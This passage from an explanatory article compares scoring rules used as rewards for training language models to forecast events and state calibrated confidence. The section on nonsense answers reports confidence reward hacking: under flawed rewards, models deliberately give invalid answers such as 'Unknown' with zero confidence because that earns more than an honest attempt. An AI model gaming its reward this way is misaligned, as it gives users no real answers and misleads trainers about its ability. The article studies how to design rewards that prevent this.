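Without the division, the Brier reward did better on both the Brier and logarithmic scores. This contradicts the three-seed result, but the difference is small and each version had only one training run. Excluding unreadable forecasts, which receive the worst possible score, reduces the gap in logarithmic score from 0.027 to about 0.010. The logarithmic reward was also at a disadvantage because its floor makes it slightly improper.

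The division affected the Brier score much more than the choice of rule did, worsening it by about 0.09 under both rewards. With the division, both versions did worse than the untrained model, which scored 0.731. Unreadable forecasts accounted for about half of the worsening under the Brier reward, but even without them the division's effect was about four times as large as the difference between the two rules. The share of forecasts that put the most probability on the correct outcome did not change significantly.

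### What other developers have used

Most developers who have published their methods trained on the Brier rule, and few tested another proper rule. Mantic, a forecasting company, came closest to a test when it trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. Mantic's researchers report in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* that training was more stable with the Brier reward than with the logarithmic one. They suggest this is because the Brier penalty has an upper limit, but they give no figures. The five-rule experiment used the same base model, and its three logarithmic runs varied slightly less in final Brier score than its three Brier runs, so the instability may depend on other settings.

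Mantic trained a model on the Brier rule and evaluated it on a rescaled logarithmic score, on which 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison, all from 2025. Brier training can evidently improve a model's logarithmic score a great deal, though Mantic's result can't show whether logarithmic training would have improved it more.

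Other developers used the Brier rule while studying different questions. Turtel and colleagues compared training algorithms in 2025, and Singh and colleagues compared training targets. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models to forecast the next day's events each evening, and the system calculated the rewards a day later, once the outcomes were known. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared the Brier reward with accuracy alone and with a combination of the two, but not with another proper rule.

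The logarithmic rule has had some success too. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news. On 293 human-written Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. It also beat a model from the same family that had seven times as many parameters but hadn't received this training. These gains can't be compared directly with Mantic's, because the models and test questions differed.

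Few developers repeat a training run for each rule, partly because large runs take so much computing time. A full *AlphaBet* run of 120 steps takes about 62 hours on 136 GPUs. Smaller models need much less. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* trained models of up to 7 billion parameters in two to three hours on a single GPU. At that size, a researcher could train on each rule with dozens of random seeds, although the results might not carry over to larger models.

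## Rewarding a model for both its answer and its confidence

The models in the five-rule experiment forecast news events that they could not affect. But when a model solves a mathematics problem and then states its confidence in the solution, it can affect what it is forecasting, because it chooses the answer. If its only reward is the Brier score of that confidence, it can get a perfect score on every problem by writing nonsense and giving it a 0% chance of being right.

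Rewarding only correct answers has the opposite fault, because the model gains nothing from stating its confidence accurately and a wild guess never scores lower than abstaining. A trainer who wants both correct answers and accurate confidence has to reward both, and the choice of scoring rule can then affect which answers the model gives.

### A reward for answering only when confident enough

Adam Kalai and three co-authors proposed a rule for tests on which a model may decline to answer. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and an error earns $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the confidence that the user requires. If the user requires 75%, an error costs 3 points. A model whose answer has a probability $q$ of being correct expects to earn

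$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

by answering. This is positive only if $q$ is above $t$, so $t$ is a decision threshold like the farmer's, and the action is giving the answer.

Multiplying these rewards by $1-t$ turns them into $1-t$ for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t$ for an error. If $y=1$ means that the model's answer is correct, whether or not it gives that answer to the user, the rescaled reward is

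$$(1-t)\,y-C_t(p,y),$$

which is the elementary score with its sign reversed, plus a bonus of $1-t$ for having a correct answer. In ordinary forecasting, a bonus that depends only on the outcome doesn't change the incentives. Here the model can influence the outcome, and the bonus gives it a reason to find a better answer.

### Averaging over users

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into a reward for a stated confidence. It first rescales the rule so that a correct answer earns 1, an error earns −1 and abstaining earns $2t-1$. Answering then has an expected reward of $2q-1$, so it still beats abstaining only if $q$ is above $t$.

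The model gives an answer and a confidence $p$. The trainer then calculates the reward at every threshold, as if the model had answered users with thresholds up to $p$ and abstained for everyone else, and averages the results. Suppose that the thresholds are spread evenly and the model states 70%. The 70% of users who receive the answer contribute 0.70 if it is correct and −0.70 if it is wrong. The other 30% contribute 0.21 either way, so the reward is 0.91 or −0.49. For any confidence $p$, the two rewards are

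$$\text{correct: } p+\int_p^1(2t-1)\,dt=1-(1-p)^2, \qquad \text{wrong: } -p+\int_p^1(2t-1)\,dt=-p^2.$$

This is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence.

Wu and colleagues also tried a distribution crowded towards both ends, with a density proportional to $1/(t(1-t))$ between a small cut-off $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. With $L=\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, the average is

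$$\text{correct: } \frac{1}{L}\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{1}{L}\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

This reward is, up to a small constant, one point for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score divided by $L$. If the cut-offs are 1% and 99%, raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 99% lowers the reward by 0.50 points, compared with 0.17 under the Brier-type reward.

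The result also depends on the rescaling. Averaging Kalai's original reward over evenly spread thresholds gives $p$ for a correct answer and $p+\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. Sean Wu and five co-authors proposed this reward, and Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call it the Brier-log hybrid in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. It behaves like half the Brier-type reward at low confidence and like a logarithmic reward at high confidence. The original rule deducts 99 points for an error at a threshold of 99% but only 1 point at 50%, so users with high thresholds have far more at stake, and the weight function is $1/(1-t)$ instead of a constant. To choose a reward, the trainer must therefore decide how much each user has at stake as well as how users' thresholds are spread.

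### Brier-type and log-type rewards compared

Wu and colleagues used each reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. They tested it on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school competition, and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems. AUC is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. The "gain" measures how much abstaining improves the ratio of correct to wrong answers. It is the logarithm of that ratio, with answers averaged over all thresholds, minus the logarithm of the ratio when the model answers everything. Higher is better for both measures.

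| Training reward | AUC, AIME 2024 | AUC, AIME 2025 | AUC, BeyondAIME | Gain, AIME 2024 | Gain, AIME 2025 | Gain, BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.877 | 0.886 | 0.786 | 0.205 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| Brier type | 0.955 | 0.951 | 0.902 | 1.153 | 1.097 | 0.802 |
| Log type | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.854 | 1.320 | 1.352 | 1.097 |

On all three tests, the Brier-type reward gave better discrimination and the log-type reward gave the larger gain. Neither reward lowered accuracy much. On BeyondAIME, the models solved 39.5% and 36.4% of the problems, compared with 36.1% after training on correct answers only.

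The larger gain is weaker evidence for the log-type reward than it looks, because excessive caution can also raise it. An answer with confidence $p$ reaches a share $p$ of evenly spread users, so the gain is the logarithm of the ratio of average confidence in correct answers to average confidence in wrong ones. If a model gives 80% to every correct answer and 40% to every wrong one, the ratio is 2. Squaring every confidence gives 64% and 16%, which raises the ratio to 4 without changing the AUC.

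Proper scores don't have this weakness. On BeyondAIME, the Brier-type model had a better Brier score than the log-type model (0.161 against 0.179, where lower is better). It also had a better logarithmic penalty (0.527 against 0.722, where lower is again better), even though the log-type model's reward emphasized that kind of score.

The scoring rule may not have caused any of these differences. Wu and colleagues trained the log-type model with GRPO, because they found it more stable for that reward, and the others with PPO. Rollouts for the same problem can now have different outcomes, since some answers may be right and others wrong. But if the GRPO run divided by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, as is standard, that would still have cancelled the weight function in every group whose answers were all right or all wrong.

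PPO also produces a confidence estimate. Its learned prediction of the reward, called the critic, minimizes a squared error, so it is in effect trained on the Brier rule. When Wu and colleagues used the critic of the model rewarded only for correct answers, it had the best Brier score on BeyondAIME (0.141) and the largest gain (1.202). It did worse on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts unlike anything in the training data, where its calibration error was 0.665. The Brier-type model's error was 0.459, a large improvement from 0.821 before training. But because that model answers only 5.8% of the questions correctly, an error of that size means it is still greatly overconfident.

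### When nonsense pays better than an honest attempt

Let $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ be the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer stated with confidence $p$. A model that has a chance $q$ of being right and says so expects to earn

$$V(q)=q\,S(q,1)+(1-q)\,S(q,0).$$

If this ever falls as $q$ rises, the model can gain by spoiling its own answer. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. For a smooth proper rule, the terms that come from changing the report cancel, which leaves

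$$V'(q)=S(q,1)-S(q,0).$$

A better answer therefore never lowers the expected reward if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence level. As confidence rises, the reward for a correct answer never falls and the reward for a wrong one never rises, so checking confidence levels near zero is enough. Tan and colleagues prove that having a proper rule and $S(0,1)\ge S(0,0)$ is together necessary and sufficient.

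The Brier-type reward meets the conditions, since both rewards are zero at zero confidence and $V(q)=q^2$. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already proposed this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and proved that it favours the answer most likely to be correct. Doubling the Brier penalty breaks the second condition, because $V(q)$ becomes $q(2q-1)$, which is negative when $q$ is between 0 and 50%. In that range, the model would do better to answer with nonsense and report zero confidence, which earns 0.

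Adding the full logarithmic score to a point for correctness also fails. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.6-0.673=-0.073$ if it answers honestly, which is less than the zero it would get for a nonsense answer with zero confidence. As Damani and colleagues point out, no finite bonus for correctness fixes this, because the logarithmic penalty for a correct answer with almost no confidence has no limit. Cutting the rule off at a minimum confidence does fix it. Wu and colleagues' log-type reward avoids the problem because it gives zero for both outcomes at its lower cut-off.

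Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, using several datasets. One contains questions that require facts from two passages. They supplied both passages for the easy questions, one for the medium questions and neither for the hard ones. The table compares the model's accuracy after training with the chance of being right below which a nonsense answer earns a higher expected reward than a real attempt.

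| Training reward | Nonsense pays below | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

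The pure scoring rules had the same effect on the other three datasets, where accuracy never exceeded 0.03%. Doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. By the end of training with such rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

How far a model exploits a flawed reward depends on the dataset. Doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but barely changed it on BigMath, an easier set. Damani and colleagues also found mixed results with the full logarithmic score. In a toy task, a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic score, it almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while with the Brier score it was right 34.4% of the time.

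On questions like those in the table, however, their 7-billion-parameter model was 59.5% accurate under the logarithmic version, close to the 62.1% it reached under the Brier version. The test questions included both necessary passages, so a model that gave up only when passages were missing could still have scored this well.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good answers either. The Brier-log hybrid meets them, but it reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%, compared with 53.1% after training that rewarded only correctness. This may be because the hybrid gives a weaker incentive to answer correctly. Raising the chance of a correct answer from zero to 30% adds 0.30 to the expected reward when only correctness counts, 0.09 under correctness plus Brier, and 0.05 under the hybrid.

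### What correctness plus Brier achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a model with each reward on 20,000 of the passage-based questions. Adding the Brier term cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy was 62.1% with the term and 63.0% without it. When they trained on mathematics problems instead, the term cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was almost unchanged. Both comparisons used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

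The improvement partly carried over to new subjects. On six other datasets, the model trained on passage-based questions had an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 when rewarded only for correct answers. A separate model trained to judge whether answers were correct did nearly as well on the original kind of question, with an error of 0.07, and had an error of 0.24 on the other datasets.

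Another way to protect accuracy is to exclude the answer from the calibration updates. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and continued training it on the Brier score alone. Accuracy fell to zero when the updates covered everything the model wrote, but stayed at 62.0% when they covered only the discussion of uncertainty and the stated confidence. The calibration error in the latter case was 0.08, compared with 0.03 from training on correctness and the Brier score together.

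### Rewards that favour overconfidence or underconfidence

As with forecasts of events, a weight function that falls as the threshold rises penalizes overestimates less than underestimates of the same size, and one that rises penalizes them more. The Brier-log hybrid puts the most weight near 100%. Under this rule, when an answer has a 50% chance of being right, stating 70% has a regret of 0.055 and stating 30% has a regret of 0.032.

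Tan and colleagues built a family of rewards on this principle. The weights are proportional to $1/(1/k+t)$ on the overconfident side and to $1/(1/k+1-t)$ on the underconfident side. A larger $k$ makes them more lopsided. Correctness plus Brier, with its constant weight, is in the middle of the family. At the ends are the reward for correct answers only, which doesn't depend on confidence, and the Brier-log hybrid. The table gives results on BigMath, from the overconfident end to the underconfident end. The last column is accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative number means overconfidence.

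| Training reward | AUC | Calibration error | Bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.528 | 0.317 | −31.7 |
| Overconfident, $k=1000$ | 0.668 | 0.183 | −18.3 |
| Overconfident, $k=4$ | 0.749 | 0.056 | −3.8 |
| Overconfident, $k=1$ | 0.767 | 0.056 | −1.5 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.820 | 0.024 | −2.4 |
| Underconfident, $k=1$ | 0.828 | 0.031 | −1.9 |
| Underconfident, $k=4$ | 0.834 | 0.044 | +4.2 |
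| Brier-log hybrid | 0.852 | 0.047 | −0.5 |

The measured biases only roughly follow the predicted order. The two rewards predicted to cause the most overconfidence did so by a wide margin, but only one of the three predicted to cause underconfidence did so on average. Tan and colleagues report similar trends for other datasets and models, except for one model that often broke the required answer format.

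Discrimination follows the order more closely than bias does, rising at every step from 0.528 to 0.852. This may be because the model solved about two-thirds of these problems, including 95% of the easiest third. Rules with more weight at high thresholds reward it more for separating nearly certain answers from merely likely ones.

An average bias near zero can also result from large errors in opposite directions that cancel out. Under correctness plus Brier, the model was underconfident by 9 points on the easiest third of the problems and by 3 points on the middle third. The overall average of −2.4 therefore implies that it was overconfident by roughly 20 points on the hardest third.

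### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A user who knows their threshold could tell it to the model, which would then answer or abstain without giving a percentage. Wu and colleagues tried this before they averaged over thresholds. They drew a random threshold for each training question, stated it in the prompt and applied Kalai's original reward. The attempt failed. On AIME 2024, the shares of abstentions and false answers hardly changed with the threshold, and the model abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues blamed the noise of training on so many thresholds at once.

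*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traced the failure mainly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose that four of eight rollouts abstain and the other four give wrong answers. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. After the division, the abstentions have an advantage of +1 and the errors −1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect on the update. The same happens whenever a group contains only two different rewards. Groups that included correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions were rare and became rarer during training.

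Removing the division restores the difference between thresholds, but it also lets the largest penalties dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all the rewards at threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$, which doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, and raised $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At $b=0$ the rewards are Kalai's, and at $b=1$ they are $1-t$ for a correct answer and $-t$ for an error. The gap between the rewards for a correct answer and an error is $(1-t)^{b-1}$, so the weights on the thresholds move from those of the Brier-log hybrid to those of the Brier rule. The weights still have to be chosen even though the prompt states the threshold, because one model has to learn to answer well at every threshold.

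With $b$ fixed at 0, the abstention rate swung sharply during training, and with $b$ fixed at 1 the model barely learned to distinguish thresholds. The gradual schedule looks better on these training curves, although He and colleagues found broadly similar final test scores for all choices of $b$.

With the gradual schedule, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to adjust to the confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% of questions. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the requested 90%. On AIME problems, the model responded to threshold changes of a single percentage point, up to a threshold of 95%, although the training thresholds stopped at 90%.

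He and colleagues also compared this method with training on Damani and colleagues' reward, for which they withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. They scored both methods with the $b=1$ rewards, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 90%. Stating a confidence scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), but stating the threshold in the prompt scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236). The larger model trained to state its confidence used only multiples of 10%, so users with thresholds of 81% and 89% would see the same answers.

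Neither method worked well on obscure facts. With both methods, the larger model's answers on SimpleQA were on average about 37 percentage points less accurate than requested. If users set a high threshold for such questions, most of the answers they received would still be wrong.

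## Choosing a rule when the users are unknown or disagree

A trainer who knows a model's users can weight each decision threshold by what those users have at stake there. A company that releases a forecasting model to the public usually can't, because it doesn't know who will act on the forecasts. Other trainers know their users, but different groups need different errors corrected. Theoretical guarantees offer some protection in both cases, but they are often too loose to show which model will serve people best.

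### The logarithmic rule as a default

*On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (Painsky and Wornell, 2018) proves that a forecaster with low logarithmic regret also has low regret under any smooth, convex proper rule. Its regret under such a rule is at most its logarithmic regret times a constant that depends only on the rule. A rule is convex if the expected penalty, plotted against the forecast, never bends downward.

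The regret integral gives a simpler version that needs neither condition. Let $f(t)$ describe how the users' stakes are spread over the thresholds, scaled so that the area under it is 1. The users' average regret is

$$R_f(p,q)=\left|\int_p^q |t-q|\,f(t)\,dt\right|=\left|\int_p^q |t-q|\;\frac{f(t)\,t(1-t)}{t(1-t)}\,dt\right|.$$

The logarithmic rule's weight is $1/(t(1-t))$, so replacing $f(t)\,t(1-t)$ with its highest value can only raise the result. This gives

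$$R_f\le M\,R_{\log},\qquad M=\max_t f(t)\,t(1-t).$$

If the thresholds are evenly spread, $f(t)=1$ everywhere and $M$ is 1/4. The same argument works for any other rule if we divide $f$ by that rule's weight, so the Brier rule's multiplier is half the highest value of $f$.

| Distribution of users' thresholds | Logarithmic multiplier | Brier multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.48 | 1.77 |
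| Beta(5,15) | 0.76 | 2.10 |
| Beta(1,99) | 0.37 | 49.5 |

The two rules have different scales, so multipliers should be compared only within a column. Users with thresholds distributed as Beta(1,99) resemble the drug reviewer who acts at 1%. Moving from users with evenly spread thresholds to this group raises the logarithmic multiplier by about half and the Brier multiplier by a factor of 99. A model can therefore have low Brier regret and still serve these users poorly, but low logarithmic regret protects them. Clipping forecasts at 0.1% removes this protection for users with thresholds below 0.1%.

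The convexity condition in Painsky and Wornell's theorem excludes many useful rules. In the Beta family it holds only when $a$ and $b$ are both between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't cover Beta(2,8), although the integral does. No constant works for the boosting rule or the elementary score at 50%, and neither rule meets the theorem's conditions, although Painsky and Wornell give constants for both. The boosting weight multiplied by $t(1-t)$ is $1/\sqrt{t(1-t)}$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

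A model trained on the logarithmic rule can stay within its regret bound and still do worse than a model trained on another rule. In the earlier example with three events and two adjustable numbers, the log-trained model had a Brier regret of 0.0051, well within its bound of 0.010, but the model trained on the Brier rule had a regret of only 0.0043.

The bound is also hard to use as a check on a finished model, because a trainer observes the average penalty but not the regret. In the three-seed experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the log-trained models had an average logarithmic penalty of 0.513. The regret can't exceed that, so the bound guarantees that evenly spread users lose at most 0.128 per question compared with knowing the true probabilities. Always answering 50% would guarantee a slightly lower maximum loss of 0.125.

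### Users who share one threshold

The multiplier $M$ grows as the users' thresholds get closer together, and is infinite if they are all the same. For example, if a user with a threshold of 50% sees a forecast just below 50% for an event with a true probability of 51%, the user loses 0.01 and the logarithmic regret is 0.0002. If the true probability is 50.1% instead, the loss falls by a factor of 10, to 0.001, but the regret falls by a factor of 100, to 0.000002. The ratio of loss to regret keeps growing as the error shrinks, so no fixed multiple of the regret can bound the loss.

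A weaker guarantee still holds. A user who makes the wrong choice never loses more than the distance between the forecast and the true probability. The logarithmic rule's weight is at least 4 at every threshold, so its regret is at least $2(p-q)^2$. Together these give

$$R_t\le|p-q|\le\sqrt{R_{\log}/2}.$$

Halving the guaranteed loss therefore requires cutting the logarithmic regret to a quarter. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) proves a similar square-root bound for any rule whose weight stays above a positive constant.

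### Protecting the worst-served group

Sharma's main result is for a trainer who can describe several possible groups of users but doesn't know which group will use the model. Each group has its own multiplier under a given rule, and the trainer wants to make the largest multiplier as small as possible. The total weight must be fixed in advance, because otherwise multiplying the reward by a thousand would divide every multiplier by a thousand without changing the best forecasts. Sharma also sets a minimum weight $m$ at every threshold, so that training rewards accuracy at all of them.

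The best weight function under these constraints is

$$w(t)=\max\bigl(m,\;F(t)/c\bigr),$$

where $F(t)$ is the highest of the groups' densities at threshold $t$. The trainer adjusts $c$ until the total weight is right, and $c$ is then the largest multiplier. Sharma calls the resulting rule the *envelope loss*, because $F$ traces the upper outline of the groups' densities.

In Sharma's worked example, one group has thresholds spread evenly between 0% and 50%, and the other between 75% and 100%. The minimum weight is 1 and the total is 2.

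| Rule | Weight, 0–50% | Weight, 50–75% | Weight, 75–100% | Largest multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum plus average of the groups | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4/3 |
| Envelope | 7/4 | 1 | 7/2 | 8/7 |

The first group's density is 2, and the second group's is 4 because its thresholds fill only a quarter of the scale. The second group's multiplier under the Brier rule is therefore twice the first's. The envelope loss moves weight toward the second group until both multipliers are 8/7. The guarantee also covers any mixture of the two groups, and small mistakes in describing the groups weaken it only slightly. The comparison excludes the logarithmic rule because its total weight is infinite.

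Sharma then tested whether a better multiplier leads to a better model. The simulation had three groups, with thresholds distributed approximately as Beta(2,8), Beta(5,5) and Beta(8,2). Sharma trained a logistic model with two inputs on 1,500 examples and repeated this with 20 random seeds. In one setting the model had the correct form. In the other, the true log-odds also included a wave and an interaction between the inputs, which the model couldn't represent. The last two columns give the regret of the worst-served group, in thousandths.

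| Training rule | Largest multiplier | Regret, correct form | Regret, wrong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | not comparable | 0.27 | 17.70 |
| Brier | 1.75 | 0.32 | 16.97 |
| Minimum plus average of the groups | 1.60 | 0.32 | 16.96 |
| Envelope | 1.22 | 0.30 | 16.98 |

The envelope loss had by far the best multiplier but no clear advantage in regret. When the model had the wrong form, the envelope loss led to slightly higher regret than the Brier rule, but the difference was much smaller than the standard errors of about 0.1. The logarithmic rule did about 4% worse than the others in that setting. In the other setting it had the lowest average regret, but the differences were again within the noise.

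A group's regret is at most the multiplier times the regret under the training rule, and changing the rule changes both the multiplier and the training regret. The multiplier also allows for the worst possible errors, which a particular model may never make. In this simulation the envelope weight stayed between 1 and about 2.9, not very different from the Brier rule's constant 2. More lopsided groups might have produced a larger effect.

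### Forecasts that suit every possible user

Kleinberg and colleagues want forecasts that work for everyone, without any list of groups. They compare the forecaster with a modest benchmark, a constant forecast equal to the share of events that happened. They call the extra loss from following the forecaster "regret", but *shortfall* is clearer here because the comparison isn't with the true probability. The *U-calibration error* is the largest total shortfall under any proper rule with penalties between −1 and 1.

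A good score under one bounded rule doesn't ensure a low U-calibration error. In one of their examples, half of all events happen, and a forecaster who always answers 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But a user with a threshold of 10% loses 0.10 per question by following the forecasts and only 0.05 by always acting. Similar examples exist for every bounded proper rule. The unbounded logarithmic rule has the same weakness. The four forecasts in the first Murphy-curve example average a logarithmic penalty of 0.48, compared with 0.69 for always answering 50%, yet a user with a threshold of 45% would do better to ignore them.

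An evaluator can check every bounded rule, to within a factor of two, using one family of scores. For each threshold, Kleinberg and colleagues define a *V-shaped* score, which is the elementary score doubled and shifted by an amount that depends only on the outcome. An honest forecaster's expected penalty, plotted against its belief, forms an upside-down V with its point at the threshold. The largest shortfall across all V-shaped scores is always at least half the U-calibration error. An evaluator can therefore look for the threshold where the forecaster's Murphy curve rises furthest above the constant forecast's curve.

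Calibrated forecasts always have a low U-calibration error, but calibration is harder to achieve than U-calibration. If an adversary chooses the outcomes of $T$ questions, the total calibration error must grow at least as fast as $T^{0.528}$. Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected U-calibration error grows only as fast as $\sqrt T$. It draws each forecast at random from a narrow range around the share of events that have happened so far. Halfway through 10,000 questions, half of its forecasts are within about 1.1 percentage points of that share. The forecasts must be random because an adversary who could predict them would make the event happen exactly when the forecast was below 50%.

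This algorithm doesn't use the content of the questions. It meets the guarantee because the benchmark doesn't use that content either, so a low U-calibration error alone is little evidence of forecasting skill.

### Matching the best forecaster for each user

*Omniprediction* is a harder benchmark that requires one forecaster to do nearly as well for each user as whichever forecaster in some class is best for that user. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) explains that this is appealing because a trainer can learn the forecaster from the data once, without considering each scoring rule separately.

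Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, show that matching the best of all possible forecasters for every user would require learning the true probabilities almost exactly. The task becomes manageable if the predictor only has to match the best forecaster in a simpler class, such as linear models. Every proper rule is a weighted sum of elementary scores, each tied to one threshold, so the largest error under any of the rules they consider equals the largest error at a single threshold. They therefore fit a separate predictor for each of many thresholds and merge the results.

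The predictors can contradict each other. In one simulation, the input $x$ is 0.05, 0.45 or 0.85, and the true probabilities are 30%, 90% and 40% respectively. The best straight line for users with a threshold of 35% puts the forecast at $x=0.05$ below 35%. The best line for users with a threshold of 75% puts that forecast above 75%, because a line can't be high only in the middle. The merging method resolves the conflict by checking how often the event happened in the cases where the two predictors disagree. The event happened in about 30% of those cases, so the merged forecast goes below 35%. Both groups of users then make the right decision at $x=0.05$. No single line could achieve this and also serve both groups well at the other two points.

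With $n$ training examples, the method's error shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$, the same as for a single rule. An older approach uses *multicalibration*, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within many overlapping groups of questions. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that the older approach's error can shrink no faster than $n^{-2/5}$ in the worst case. For 10,000 examples, the two rates are 0.010 and 0.025, ignoring constants.

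They also tested the methods on 43 competition entrants' forecasts of whether Walmart stores would sell at least one unit of a product on a given day. For each threshold, they picked the entrant that did best on a sample from one day, then merged the chosen forecasts using data from a week later. Given enough data, their merging method and one based on a two-player game had similar errors. A method that aimed for calibration did worse than using the best single entrant.

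These results assume that training and test questions come independently from the same distribution. In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) study questions that arrive one at a time, with outcomes that an adversary may choose. They prove that, for every forecaster, there is some bounded proper rule under which it falls short of the best predictor in the comparison class by at least $T/12$ in expectation over $T$ questions, even if the class contains only two straight-line predictors.

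The proof relies on users with a single threshold. The outcomes are coin flips, so nobody can predict them, and each outcome determines which half of an interval the next question comes from. In hindsight, there is always a threshold at which one of the two predictors was right every time.

Better guarantees are possible for *mixable* rules, which include the Brier and logarithmic rules but not the elementary scores, whose penalties jump. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm whose shortfall under every mixable proper rule grows about as fast as $T^{1/3}$, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better. If the trainer cares only about a finite list of such rules, the shortfall need not grow with $T$. A single forecaster can achieve this for the Brier and logarithmic rules and still meet the $T^{1/3}$ guarantee for all other mixable proper rules.

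### What language-model training lacks

The algorithms for questions that arrive in sequence adjust after every outcome, whereas a language model trains on a fixed set of resolved questions, and the questions it answers afterwards may take months to resolve. The algorithms also solve an equation to choose each forecast, or the distribution they draw it from. A language model's forecasts vary between rollouts, but that variation doesn't follow any such equation.

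The benchmark class is a larger obstacle. These methods require a class that is finite or easy to search, such as straight-line models or 43 existing forecasters. For a language model, the natural benchmark is how well it could have done if trained for one particular user, and nobody knows how to search that class. Applying Gibbs and Tibshirani's method literally would mean training a separate model for every threshold. Their formula gives 64 thresholds for 7,076 questions, the size of the training set in the five-rule experiment. The theory also requires fresh questions at each round of merging, and news questions aren't independent when several concern the same story.

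The merging step is easier to adopt because it works with any existing forecasts. A trainer with a few finished models could merge their forecasts without retraining the models.

### Checking the Murphy curve and recalibrating

A simpler approach is to train on one rule and then plot the model's Murphy curve on resolved questions it hasn't seen. The curve should be lower than a constant forecast's at every threshold and, ideally, lower than that of whatever people would otherwise use, such as a market price. If it is higher at some thresholds, the model serves users who act at those thresholds worse than the alternative would. The remedy depends on whether the model's forecasts are miscalibrated or it lacks the information.

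*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction by splitting the average penalty into two parts, similar to those in the solar-flare comparison. The *calibration error* is the part that the best possible relabelling of the forecasts would remove, and the *refinement error* is the rest.

Suppose a forecaster says 1%, 5%, 70% and 70% for four kinds of event with true probabilities of 2%, 18%, 40% and 60%. Recalibration could change these forecasts to 2%, 18%, 50% and 50%, which match those of forecaster A above, but it could not separate the last two kinds of event, because both get the same forecast. Even perfectly calibrated models can therefore suit different users, as forecasters A and B did.

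Recalibration doesn't require another choice of scoring rule. *Isotonic regression*, the method behind the recalibrated solar-flare scores, merges neighbouring groups of forecasts whenever their observed frequencies are in the wrong order. Suppose events happened on 4 of 20 questions with a forecast of 10%, 2 of 20 with a forecast of 20%, and 4 of 10 with a forecast of 60%. The first two groups are out of order, so the method merges them into one with a forecast of 15%, and it changes the 60% forecasts to 40%. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (2013) proves that, among adjustments that never reverse the order of two forecasts, this one gives the best score on the recalibration data under every regular proper rule. With enough fresh data, it also limits the expected calibration error, according to *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026).

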